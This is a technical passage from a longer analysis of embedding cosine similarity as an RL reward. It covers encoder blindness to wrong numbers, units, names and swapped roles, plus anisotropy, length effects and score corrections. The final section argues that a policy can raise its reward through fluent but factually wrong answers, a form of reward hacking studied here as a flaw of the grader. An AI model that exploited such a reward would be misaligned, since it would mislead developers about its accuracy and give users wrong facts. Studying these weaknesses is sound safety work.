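Right answers still average about 0.6 higher than wrong ones, but closely worded answers average about 1.9 higher than freely worded ones. With a good encoder and a group this evenly mixed, training would therefore push the policy towards correct answers, but about three times as hard towards the reference's phrasing. If the first and last rows were removed, the only right answer would be freely worded and the only wrong one closely worded, and the update would favour the wrong answer. With an encoder at the bottom of Frias's range, correctness would contribute almost nothing to the update in either case.

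How often groups resemble the even mixture or the lopsided one depends on the prompts and the policy. None of these tests used groups of answers sampled during training, so to find out, a developer would have to label some of the policy's own answers and check how cosine similarity ranks them within each group.

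## Wrong numbers, units and names

The drift guard that Frias audited handled changed quantities even worse than negations, but that result combines numbers with units and is based on few sentences. Other researchers have tested numbers, names and word order with many more encoders. Most studied search or short isolated phrases, so their results don't apply directly to scoring an answer against a reference.

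### Six kinds of error

| Error | Reference answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changed digit | The bridge is 340 metres long. | The bridge is 390 metres long. |
| Changed order of magnitude | The bridge is 340 metres long. | The bridge is 3400 metres long. |
| Changed unit | The bridge is 340 metres long. | The bridge is 340 feet long. |
| Changed date | The bridge opened in 1932. | The bridge opened in 1952. |
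| Entity swap | Watson designed the bridge. | Wilson designed the bridge. |
| Exchanged roles | Company A acquired Company B. | Company B acquired Company A. |

The size of an error has little to do with how much text it changes. Writing "g" for "mg" removes one letter but multiplies a dose by a thousand. Swapping the subject and object of a sentence can reverse who did what while changing only the word order. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) distinguishes invented names and dates from relational errors, which connect real entities wrongly, so no single word is false.

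Numbers within one answer also serve different purposes. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which tests whether graders of medical answers notice harmful errors, treats a wrong dose and wrong timing (frequency, interval, schedule or duration) as separate kinds of error.

### How numbers and names reach the encoder

An encoder receives a number as tokens, not as a quantity. Some tokenizers have a single token for a common number and split rarer ones into pieces. For example, "1,100" can become "1", "," and "100" (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025, *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*). Other tokenizers, including those of the Qwen3 encoders, split every number into single digits. Either way, the encoder has to learn from its training texts that an extra zero means ten times as much.

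Training does little to teach an encoder to distinguish one number or name from another. Encoders are built from language models, which learn by predicting tokens from the surrounding text, and tokens that fit the same contexts tend to get similar vectors. Almost any number fits between "take" and "mg", and the names of two painkillers or two insurance companies appear in much the same kinds of sentence. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey of search methods, an embedding often captures the type of answer needed, such as a location, without separating the right location from its neighbours.

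*Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that two older sets of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec, accurately encoded the size of numbers up to 1,000. BERT, which works with pieces of words, was less exact. The paper tested the vectors of individual tokens, before any pooling into a sentence embedding.

### Digits count for more than quantities

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, embedded short phrases such as "5 meters" with 24 encoders. For each phrase, they ranked the others once by cosine similarity and once by the true physical difference. The two rankings agreed on 68% of pairs on average, compared with 50% by chance, and the best encoder reached 75%. Larger and newer encoders were not clearly better.

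The two encoders that Opitz and Michail examined most closely placed "2.5 meters" nearer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", presumably because 2.5 and 7.5 look alike. To test this explanation, they drew 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals and compared the cosines with both numerical distance and edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another). In 19 of the 24 encoders, the cosine followed the written form more closely than the value. EmbeddingGemma, a recent encoder from Google, was an extreme case, with a rank correlation of 0.52 for the written form and 0.03 for the value.

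This is not always a problem for a grader. If the answer must match a reference value of 500 exactly, the encoder only has to detect that the numerals differ. But edit distance is a poor guide to how serious an error is. Changing 500 to 5000 takes one inserted character, while changing it to 498 takes three replacements. If cosine similarity follows edit distance, a tenfold error can score higher than a trivial rounding difference.

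Correct answers can lose score for the same reason. Opitz and Michail compared quantities with their exact equivalents in other units, which ideally would have a cosine close to 1. In the small Qwen3 encoder, the best-matched pair of units, seconds and milliseconds, reached only about 0.9. In all-mpnet-base-v2, the match got much worse as the quantities grew. The Qwen3 encoder also placed "nine liters" far from every amount written in digits, even "9 liters". These tests show what an answer can lose by expressing the right quantity differently, but not how much of its score it keeps when it gives the right numeral with the wrong unit.

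It's less clear whether the quantity is missing from the vector or has little influence on the cosine. Opitz and Michail fitted a weight to the difference between two embeddings at each coordinate, much as Cao did for negation. The average rank correlation with true distance rose only from 0.33 to 0.36 on held-out phrases, and no encoder exceeded 0.52. They conclude that a badly calibrated similarity function is not the explanation. This seems slightly too strong, because weighting coordinates one at a time could miss a quantity encoded in a combination of many coordinates.

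Deng and colleagues tried to read the number directly from an answer's embedding with a linear model, and concluded that this worked better with older, smaller encoders than with those built from large language models. Their figures don't support that conclusion. They report adjusted R², a measure of fit that normally cannot exceed 1, with values from 1.01 to 4.98. Values above 1 arise when the embedding has more coordinates than there are test items, and in that case a higher value means a worse fit. If they applied the usual formula to 300 held-out answers, the value of 1.01 for several large encoders corresponds to an ordinary R² of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, and the 4.98 for MiniLM to slightly below zero. On that reading, several large encoders preserve the number quite well, and the problem lies more in the cosine comparison than in the embedding. The test would need to be rerun to confirm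 this.

### Exchanged roles

Averaging token vectors gives the same result in any order, so an embedding pooled this way reflects word order only because each token's vector already depends on the tokens around it. Jina AI, a company that makes encoders, published a few examples, measured with its own encoders, in which word order had little effect on the embedding.

| Pair of texts | Cosine |
|---|---|
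| "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" | 0.988 |
| "She ate dinner before watching the movie" and "She watched the movie before eating dinner" | 0.983 |
| "Coffee tastes better than tea" and "Tea tastes better than coffee" | 0.946 |

Averaging is probably not the only cause. When Jina AI scrambled "Berlin is the capital of Germany" into nonsense, the cosine with the original was 0.93 both for an encoder that averages and for bge-base-en-v1.5, which keeps only the vector of a special first token. Jina AI suspects that contrastive training, which pulls paired texts together and pushes others apart, makes encoders lose some of the sentence structure that language models learn earlier. Three hand-picked pairs can illustrate the fault but are weak evidence of how common it is.

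Larger tests give conflicting results on whether role swaps or negations fool encoders more often. In the study by Li and colleagues, negations did. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended the same method to more than 275 languages and found the opposite. Negation was the easiest of its four edits to detect on all three collections of texts, and role swaps were among the harder ones.

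The results most likely differ because the tests made different comparisons. In the test by Li and colleagues, the altered sentence shared more words with the original than the paraphrase did. Michail and colleagues tested whether an original English sentence or its altered version was closer to a translation in another language. Neither version shares much vocabulary with the translation, so the result depends more on meaning. Li and colleagues also swapped any two elements of the sentence, while Michail and colleagues swapped the one who acts and the one acted upon. An embedding reward normally compares texts in one language, so an answer with swapped roles keeps every word of the reference and benefits fully from the shared wording.

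### One wrong word in a long answer

Averaging also dilutes a single error. Suppose an encoder averages n token vectors, and a wrong word changes one of them by a vector at right angles to the average and r times as long. The average then shifts by only 1/n of that change, and the cosine with the original is

cos = 1 / √(1 + r²/n²) ≈ 1 − r²/(2n²)

With r = 1, the error lowers the reward by 0.005 in a ten-token answer and by 0.00005, a hundredth as much, in a hundred-token answer.

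That tiny gap would matter if the answers were otherwise identical, but long answers rarely differ in only one word. If a rewording changes k tokens in unrelated directions, it lowers the similarity by about k times as much as the single error does. An answer that gets every fact right but rewords thirty tokens would therefore lose about thirty times as much similarity as one that copies the reference with one wrong number. In a real encoder, changing a token also changes the vectors of its neighbours, so these figures are only a rough guide.

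Measurements also suggest that surrounding text makes a changed detail harder for encoders to detect. Michail and colleagues altered one sentence in each text, regardless of the text's length. The encoders were about 15% less accurate at picking the original for paragraphs than for single sentences in one collection, and 16% less accurate in another. Deng and colleagues wrote a thousand sentences about a shareholder that differed only in a number from 1 to 1,000 and embedded them with the largest Qwen3 encoder. Cosines between sentences with neighbouring numbers clustered close to 1, but they were clearly lower when the researchers embedded the numbers alone.

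In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) replaced between one and ten words in news items that averaged about 39 words. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, an older model, the cosine stayed above roughly 0.80 even when the replacements were random common words. Antonyms lowered it about as much as synonyms did. These results compare only the passage around each replaced word, and comparing whole texts gave higher cosines. *DLI-IT*, a system that identifies medicines from photographs of their labels, had the same problem in practice. When the average of the word vectors includes the label's storage instructions, cautions and address, it no longer represents the drug.

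### Finding a document and scoring an answer

Most of the evidence on names and dates comes from search, where an encoder compares a question with many passages. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) tested DPR, an early search system built on encoders, with simple factual questions. DPR did well when a question named a very common entity but got worse quickly as the entities became rarer. BM25, which matches words instead of embeddings, was less sensitive to rarity. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes a similar blind spot for rare entities. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) reports that encoders of all sizes often fail to match short phrases naming an entity or event with the right image caption, so using a bigger encoder apparently doesn't solve the problem.

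*TEMPS* (2026) reports that embedding search systems match topics well but time poorly. With an added component that represents time separately, a system ranked the right result first for 25.4% of queries on one benchmark, compared with 19.9% for the best earlier method designed for time. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) tested search on documents full of numbers. When questions asked for one printed number from a named row and column, embedding search succeeded 12.5% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a system that navigates the document through explicit operations.

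These search failures are hard to translate into reward scores. A search system has to find the right passage among thousands of similar ones, using a question that doesn't contain the answer. A grader compares each answer with a reference that already includes the correct name or number, so an answer that repeats it has an advantage.

In their main test, Deng and colleagues gave 13 encoders a question such as "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?" and two answers, one with a ratio of 220 and one with 180. On average, the encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Because 220 and 180 are equally far from 200, an encoder that represented numerical distance perfectly could still fail this test unless it also represented what "above" requires. *NumColBERT* (2026) also attributes much of embedding search's weakness on numerical conditions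 to comparisons of this kind. The answer with 220 would probably score higher than the one with 180 against a reference that says 220, if the wording were otherwise the same.

Accuracy varied with number format, which is more relevant to a grader. It was highest, at 62%, for numbers such as 0.8, and no better than chance for four-digit whole numbers. It was lower for numbers with more significant figures. Large whole numbers and decimals are more likely to be split into several tokens, but Deng and colleagues found that spelling the numbers out in words improved accuracy only slightly, so tokenization can explain only part of the problem.

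Two studies tested something closer to scoring an answer. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) compared short texts about fifty people named John with different surnames. Cosine similarity distinguished texts about different people from exact matches, except for a few whose cosine rounded to 1, so the embeddings evidently reflected the surname. But an exact match has a cosine of 1 by definition, so a threshold just below 1 would also reject every paraphrase.

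*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested embedding methods for detecting wrong answers. On one dataset, the methods separated right answers from wrong ones completely. On HaluEval, where the wrong answers are plausible and close in meaning to the source, they flagged every correct answer as wrong. The result does not show whether names, numbers or other errors caused this failure, but it suggests that a detector's success on crude errors is weak evidence that it will catch subtle ones.

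### A dosing instruction

Suppose the reference answer is "Take 500 mg of paracetamol every six hours." The overlap figures below are Jaccard indices.

| Answer | Verdict | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Take 0.5 g of paracetamol four times a day. | Correct | 0.21 |
| Take 5000 mg of paracetamol every six hours. | Ten times the dose | 0.78 |
| Take 500 g of paracetamol every six hours. | Wrong unit, a thousand times the dose | 0.78 |
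| Take 500 mg of naproxen every six hours. | Wrong drug | 0.78 |

None of these studies reports cosines for a set like this, and they can't be inferred from word overlap, because the three wrong answers have the same overlap with the reference but could still receive quite different scores. The closest published evidence is Frias's result for changed quantities and units in short instructions. The correct answer here could score low because it changes the numeral, the unit and most of the phrasing.

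Developers of clinical similarity measures have tried to account for such details. *Deep learning with sentence embeddings pre-trained on biomedical corpora* adds separate comparisons of medical terms and of numbers, after its developers noticed that numbers in prescriptions appear both as digits and as words. *Adapting Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers (BERT)* adds a graph of medications for part of its data. Matching the number, unit and drug name exactly would catch all three wrong answers above, but the program would also need to recognize 0.5 g as 500 mg.

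Of the six kinds of error, a changed number inside a longer sentence is probably the hardest to detect from cosine similarity. Deng and colleagues found cosines close to 1 for neighbouring numbers across a thousand sentences, though with only one encoder, and Frias's results on quantities agree. Exchanged roles produce similarly high cosines in Jina AI's examples, but those are few and were chosen to show failure. There are too few direct measurements to rank wrong units, dates and drug names. A fair ranking would require testing all six errors in the same sentences with the same encoders.

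A swapped entity may be easier to detect than a changed digit. A tokenizer may split an unusual name into five pieces, so replacing the name changes five of the vectors in the average instead of one. The sensitivity to spelling that makes encoders poor at quantities may also help with identifiers. Opitz and Michail point out that string similarity can be useful for product codes, version numbers and dates. A completely different serial number would therefore probably move the embedding a good deal, especially in a short answer, while transposing two digits might hardly move it. Changing a name can move an embedding a long way even if the encoder has learned almost nothing about the person, so this is consistent with the poor search results for rare names.

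## Why wrong answers start with a high score: anisotropy, topic words and length

Cosine similarity is rarely near zero, even for texts about different things. Cao looked at sentence pairs that human annotators had rated between 0 and 0.2 for similarity. Most encoders gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, and E5 encoders gave them cosines between 0.6 and 1. A wrong answer that addresses the question usually scores even higher, because it shares the reference's subject and much of its vocabulary.

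Anisotropy is the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions. It raises every cosine score, even between unrelated texts, and people often blame it for the high scores of wrong answers. Insensitivity to facts is a separate fault, in which making an answer wrong lowers its score much less than harmlessly rewording it does. An encoder can have either fault without the other, and most of the usual corrections address only anisotropy.

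### A shared part and a remainder

Take a large and varied collection of texts, embed each one at length one, and let m be the average of all these vectors. Any embedding is then m plus a remainder, so the answer is a = m + rₐ and the reference is b = m + r_b. Expanding the dot product gives

a · b = ‖m‖² + m · rₐ + m · r_b + rₐ · r_b

The remainders average to zero over the whole collection, so the last three terms also average to zero for two texts drawn at random, and the expected cosine is ‖m‖². *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) defines two common measures of anisotropy: the average cosine of random pairs, and the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. For vectors of length one, the first measure is ‖m‖² and the second is ‖m‖.

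A training step compares answers to the same prompt. For two answers with remainders r₁ and r₂, the terms ‖m‖² and m · r_b are identical and cancel, leaving

r_b · (r₁ − r₂) + m · (r₁ − r₂)

The first term depends on the reference, but the second depends only on how close each answer is to the average text, so answers with bland, general wording can gain from it on every prompt.

Anisotropy also squeezes the scores together, because a long shared part leaves less length for the remainder. The simplest case is one where every remainder is at right angles to m. Writing s for ‖m‖² and c for the cosine between the two remainders, the score is then

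cos(a, b) = s + (1 − s)c

The values of c below are invented.

| Text compared with the reference | c | Cosine if s = 0.02 | Cosine if s = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Unrelated text | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The score gap between the right and wrong answers shrinks from about 0.10 to 0.03, but every other gap shrinks by the same factor. Insensitivity to facts would show up in c, for instance if c were 0.95 for the wrong answer and 0.80 for the correct one. Changing s would then change both scores, but the wrong answer would still score higher.

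### How crowded the encoders are

Researchers first described anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a narrow cone, in language models. In 2019 Ethayarajh found it in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, with more crowding in the upper layers, and Jun Gao and colleagues found similar crowding in the word embeddings of text-generating models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) describes whitening, which transforms finished embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, and contrastive training, which changes the encoder, as two responses to anisotropy. Wang and Isola proved that, in the limit of very many negative examples, the contrastive loss favours alignment (paired texts lie close together) and uniformity (texts as a whole spread evenly over the sphere).

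Steck and colleagues argued in 2024 that the cosine is arbitrary for some linear models, because stretching a coordinate in one set of vectors and shrinking it in the other changes the cosine without changing any prediction. Encoders trained on the cosine itself leave less room for this rescaling, but typical scores still differ widely from one encoder to another.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured 19 models on sentences from seven datasets. Six of the models show the range of results.

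| Model | Contrastively trained | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| BERT-base | No | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| BGE-base | Yes | 0.316 | 0.3% |
| all-mpnet-base | Yes | 0.016 | 0.3% |

Contrastive training often spreads embeddings out, but E5-large gives random pairs a higher cosine than plain BERT does. A likely reason is its low temperature, the constant by which the training loss divides each cosine before comparing a text's true partner with the other texts in the batch. According to Tacheny, E5 uses 0.01. At that setting, if the true partner's cosine is 0.10 higher than another text's, the partner gets e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as much weight, and the loss is already close to zero. At a temperature of 0.05, the same gap gives it only about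 seven times as much weight. Training at 0.01 therefore does little to push the cosines of unrelated texts below 0.7.

This raised baseline has little effect on how well an encoder ranks pairs by similarity. The six encoders Tacheny tested all had similar rank correlations with human similarity ratings, from 0.81 to 0.86. But the share of the same benchmark pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% for all-mpnet-base to 84.5% for gte-base. Pairs that scored close to 0.8 had an average human rating of about 0.7 or more with some encoders and only about 0.2 with others.

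The last column of the table measures another form of crowding, in which a few directions hold most of the variation. Either form can occur without the other, because adding the same vector to every embedding raises all the cosines but does not change the variance. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) makes this distinction for IsoScore, which measures how evenly embeddings vary in all directions and is unaffected by such a shift. By Parupudi's measure, E5-large is therefore well spread despite its high cosines.

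Parupudi removed the ten strongest directions from each model's embeddings. The average rank correlation between cosine and the human labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42 in the nine crowded models but fell by 0.014 in the ten well-spread ones, presumably because the removed directions carried useful information there. Most encoders that a developer would choose for a grader are well-spread, so this repair would do little to improve them.

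The same study gives good evidence that a well-spread encoder can still miss changes in meaning. Two of its datasets label pairs of texts by whether they have the same meaning. On ordinary questions from Quora, the well-spread encoders' similarity scores had an average correlation of 0.593 with the labels. On PAWS, where pairs with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings both share nearly all their words, the average was 0.236. Five other ways of comparing the vectors, which had helped on crowded models, gave these encoders no measurable gain on PAWS.

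For encoders built from large language models, evenness also depends on the instruction that precedes the text. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with several such encoders. With gte-Qwen2, the IsoScore (1 is perfectly even) was 0.078 after an instruction for similarity tasks and 0.005 after one for classification. Larger models generally had lower values. Changing the instruction is therefore likely to change the cosine scores from the same encoder. Neither Parupudi nor Tacheny measured the Qwen3 encoders or EmbeddingGemma, so it is largely unknown how crowded the newest encoders are.

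### Why the topic counts for so much

Contrastive training uses pairs of texts that belong together, which developers collect in bulk, such as a question and its answer, a title and its article, or two duplicate questions. The texts in a pair almost always share a topic, while the texts to be pushed away are often the other texts in the same batch, which are usually about something else. An encoder can pick out the right partner by topic alone, and once it does so reliably, the loss provides little further training signal. A "not" or a wrong date rarely determines which texts belong together. The human similarity ratings that developers use to compare encoders do little to correct this because, as Cao pointed out, they mostly measure shared topic.

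Names and other nouns probably contribute most of the topical information in a pooled vector, since words such as "the" and "not" occur in texts on every subject. The best available evidence comes from search. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) splits similarity scores into contributions from individual word pairs. For a question such as "Where was James Paul Maher born?", a match on the person's name added more to the score than the words that answered the question.

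The researchers then built 250 pairs of documents. In each pair, the first document repeated the name from the question and added a sentence about that person or thing, but did not contain the answer. The second contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. All eight search models scored the first document higher in more than 90% of pairs, and six of them did so in more than 97%.

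This test deliberately combined repetition, brevity and early position to favour the document without the answer. When the documents differed only in whether they contained the answer, most of the models favoured the one that did. The answer therefore had some influence on the score, but the other features easily outweighed it. The percentages do not carry over to a grader, which compares two answers instead of a question and a document. Still, the result makes it plausible that an answer full of the right nouns would score well, whatever it claimed about them.

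The models also gave higher scores when the question and document used the same form of a name than when one had "US" and the other "United States". A grader with this bias would give a correct answer a lower score for using a different form of a name from the reference.

Words unrelated to the topic can also raise the baseline if every text contains them. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) added the same seven words of field labels, such as "Vendor name" and "Price", to each invoice in a set, and cosines rose both within and between categories. A training set whose answers all follow one template should show the same effect.

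### Longer answers and the order of sentences

Extra sentences pull an answer away from a short reference even if they are correct. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, give a formula for a text whose embedding is the plain average of its k sentence embeddings. If D is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between those sentences, the average cosine between the whole text and its own sentences is

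√(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

If an answer contains the reference sentence word for word plus three more true sentences, and D is 0.5, the formula gives a typical cosine with the reference of about 0.79. A one-sentence denial of the reference could easily score 0.95. Real encoders read the whole text at once instead of averaging its sentences. Still, when Gao and colleagues tested one, more varied texts lay further from their own sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Fayyaz and colleagues found the same effect in search, where a sentence scored higher alone than with the rest of its document attached.

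If the reference is long as well, averaging has the opposite effect and raises the cosine. Let S be the average cosine between two sentences from a collection. For two texts that each average n sentences drawn at random from it, the expected cosine is roughly

nS / (1 + (n − 1)S)

Gao and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.4 between single sentences with bge-large. For texts of ten sentences each, the formula gives a cosine of 0.87 between texts, because averaging partly cancels the sentences' individual features and keeps the part they share.

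Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to length itself. An earlier explanation is that the attention mechanism smooths out differences between token vectors more strongly as a text grows. Gao and colleagues attribute the effect to the mixing of topics. They lengthened sentences tenfold by repeating each one or by attaching nine random others. In a collection of paper abstracts, attaching random sentences reduced the average distance between texts about three times as much as repetition did. Topic mixing therefore seems to matter more, although repetition also had some effect. When a grader uses long references, any long answer that covers the expected subtopics can start with a high cosine, and a single wrong fact changes the average very little.

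Cosine similarity also depends on where text appears in a document. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared whole documents with their own parts using text-embedding-3-large, the encoder behind OpenAI's cosine grader. On one dataset, the cosine was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. This could be partly because opening paragraphs often summarize a document. But when Fayyaz and colleagues moved the same sentence to different places among unrelated ones, the score was highest when that sentence came first.

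*Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists suggested causes of positional bias that include contrastive training, writers' habit of putting the main point first, and the truncation of long texts. An answer that opens in the reference's words and goes wrong in its last sentence would probably lose less similarity than one that opens with the error. Developers can test their own encoder with the procedure in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024), which inserts or deletes text at the beginning, middle or end and measures how much the cosine changes.

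### Shifting and rescaling the score

Stretching crowded scores, a common first response, has no effect on training when the cosine is the only reward. Mapping the range from 0.7 to 1 onto 0 to 1, for example, leaves the advantages unchanged because group normalization removes any constant shift or stretch. Rounding is a minor exception. In bfloat16, a number format popular in training, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so smaller differences can vanish if the program calculates the cosine in that format.

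When the cosine is added to other rewards, a shift still cancels, but the scale matters. Suppose the wrong answer in the first table earns a bonus of 0.05 for tidy formatting and the correct answer does not. The correct answer still leads by 0.90 to 0.85 with the well-spread encoder, but the wrong answer leads by 0.99 to 0.97 with the crowded one. The policy therefore learns to favour the wrong answer with the crowded encoder, even though both encoders give the correct answer the higher cosine. A shift matters only when it affects answers unequally, for instance when badly formatted answers get a fixed score of 0 instead of their cosine, or when the program multiplies the cosine by another reward.

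Tacheny proposes a more flexible correction, which fits an increasing curve to human similarity ratings for each encoder. This makes encoders much easier to compare. Among pairs accepted at a cut-off of 0.8, the share that people also rated at least 0.8 ranged across encoders from 29% to 73% before calibration and from 79% to 86% afterwards. When the calibrated score is used as a reward, the curve can change the relative gaps between answers in a group but cannot reverse their order, so a denial that outscored a correct paraphrase before calibration will not score below it afterwards. The calibrated score also reflects whatever the human ratings measure, which is largely topic.

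### Cutting off low scores

Thresholds are common in evaluation. Arize, whose documentation includes a ready-made cosine evaluator, gives 0.7 as an example of "close enough" for OpenAI's encoders. A threshold reward can be either a pass/fail score or the amount by which the cosine exceeds the cut-off, with 0 for anything below it. The table shows both, with a cut-off of 0.85, for the invented scurvy answers whose cosines were 0.92, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.60.

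| Sampled answer | Advantage from raw cosine | Pass/fail | Amount above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. | +0.97 | +1.00 | +1.57 |
| Scurvy results from a lack of vitamin D. | +0.65 | +1.00 | +0.17 |
| Not getting enough ascorbic acid. | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.87 |
| Sailors got it on long voyages. | −1.62 | −1.00 | −0.87 |

Pass/fail scoring gives the vitamin D answer full credit. The second form gives it much less, but both forms score the correct answer about ascorbic acid as low as the answer about sailors.

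When every answer in a group falls below the cut-off, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This happens most on prompts where the policy's answers are still far from the reference. With pass/fail scoring, the policy also learns nothing from groups in which every answer passes. As a rough illustration, suppose eight answers passed independently at the rates Tacheny found for a cut-off of 0.8. With e5-base, where 82.6% of pairs passed, all eight would pass about 22% of the time. With all-mpnet-base, where 17.5% passed, all eight would fail about 21% of the time. Answers to one prompt resemble each other, so the real share of wasted groups would probably be higher.

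### Subtracting the average reference

Some training setups try to remove the shared part directly. They average the embeddings of all the reference answers in the dataset, scale the result to length one, and reward an answer with

v_gen · (v_ref − v_mean)

where v_gen is the embedding of the model's answer, v_ref that of its reference and v_mean the scaled average. All three vectors have length one, so the reward is the answer's cosine with its own reference minus its cosine with the average reference. *CASE* (2025) reports a related effect outside training: subtracting a shared vector from a set of embeddings spread them out and lowered their cosines with the average.

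The correction works well against generic text, as these invented cosines show.

| Answer | Cosine with reference | Cosine with average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of the reference | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Correct, freely worded | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| "Many factors can affect a person's health." | 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.15 |

The generic sentence scores higher than the correct answer on raw cosine, but scores lowest after the subtraction. More generally, one fixed answer given to every prompt earns −(1 − ℓ) v_gen · v_mean on average, where ℓ is the length of the average reference embedding before it is scaled to unit length. This reward can be positive only if the answer's embedding points away from the average reference.

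But copying the reference no longer earns the highest possible reward. If the reference has a cosine of 0.65 with the average, an exact copy earns 0.35, while a vector in the direction of v_ref − v_mean would earn about 0.84. There may be no real text with that embedding, but the reward rises as an answer exaggerates whatever distinguishes the reference from the average, such as its rarer nouns.

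In the table, the denial's lead over the correct answer stays at 0.26 after the subtraction. If an error moves the answer's embedding by d, the raw cosine changes by d · v_ref, and the subtraction only adds −d · v_mean. The average reference, v_mean, contains no information about whether this particular reference affirms or denies something.

The subtraction can weaken the penalty for a denial. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one coordinate is 0.14 for affirmative texts and −0.14 for negated ones, and that nearly all the references are affirmative. The average is then also about 0.14 in that coordinate, so v_ref − v_mean is close to zero there for an affirmative reference, and the small penalty of 0.04 for a denial almost disappears. The penalty roughly doubles for references that deny something, but there are too few of them to make up for the loss.

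## What a model can gain from fluent but wrong answers

A policy trained on an embedding reward might learn facts, style or some of each. The argument that it can raise its reward without becoming more accurate has five steps:

1. A wrong detail usually lowers the cosine only slightly.
2. Differences in wording and topic usually change it more.
3. Training acts on differences in score within a group, whatever causes them.
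4. The policy can produce answers that are well worded and wrong.
5. Training can therefore raise the reward without raising accuracy.

Measurements of encoders on negations, numbers and names support the first two steps, although none of them used answers sampled during training. The third step follows from the advantage formula, most clearly when a group has only two answers. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5.

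The fourth step depends on the policy and the prompt. If the policy always answers a question correctly, there is no wrong answer in the group to reinforce, and if it never does, even a perfect grader has no correct answer to reward. The argument applies to questions the policy sometimes gets right, which are also the ones where training could help most. It shows only that reward can rise without accuracy improving. Whether this happens depends on how wording and correctness are related among the sampled answers.

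### One fact and a wording score

The earlier example of an encoder that stores polarity in one coordinate, as 0.14 or −0.14, gives a simple model of this. Multiplying that coordinate in the answer by the same coordinate in the reference gives about +0.02 if the two agree and −0.02 if they don't. The other coordinates hold the remaining 0.98 of each vector's squared length. If w is the cosine between those other parts, then

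reward = 0.98w + 0.02s

where s is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The wording match, w, covers everything except the fact, including phrasing, topic, length and format. Getting the fact wrong costs 0.04, which is inside the range of average gaps that Frias measured. The values of w below are invented.

| Sampled answer | w | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.80 | 0.804 | −1.64 |
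| Right | 0.85 | 0.853 | +0.57 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.862 | +0.98 |
| Wrong | 0.88 | 0.842 | +0.09 |

A wrong answer scores highest and a right one lowest. The two right answers' advantages add up to −1.07 and the two wrong answers' to +1.07, so on balance this step favours the error. In general, a wrong answer outscores a right one when its w is higher by more than 0.04/0.98, or about 0.041.

That isn't a large difference in phrasing. Suppose w follows the same normal distribution for right and wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A random wrong answer then outscores a random right one 28% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.72, close to Frias's median on matched pairs.

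In this model, accuracy also adds little to the reward. If a policy goes from guessing at random between two versions of a fact to getting it right every time, its average s rises from 0 to 1 and its reward rises by 0.02. Raising w by about 0.02 increases the reward by the same amount, and the policy might do this by starting its answers the way the references start.

### The best answer when the reference is hidden

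The policy has to answer without seeing the reference, so the most it can do is score well on average against the references that might be there. Call a reference plausible if neither the prompt nor anything the policy has learned rules it out. Let a be the embedding of the answer and b that of the reference, both of length one. The expected reward is

E[a · b] = a · E[b] = a · μ

where μ is the average embedding of the plausible references, each weighted by its probability. The expectation can move inside because the dot product is linear in b. The answer with the highest expected reward is therefore the one with the largest dot product with μ.

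Translation researchers use the same step to save computing time. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a program samples many translations of a sentence, treats each one as a possible reference, and picks the translation with the highest average score against all of them. Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, replaced the many references with a few averaged vectors, which assumes that the score is roughly linear. Using a single average lowered quality by about 0.5% in one experiment, while using 16 or more gave better results than the full calculation. Their metric was not linear, but with a plain cosine, a single average gives the expected score exactly.

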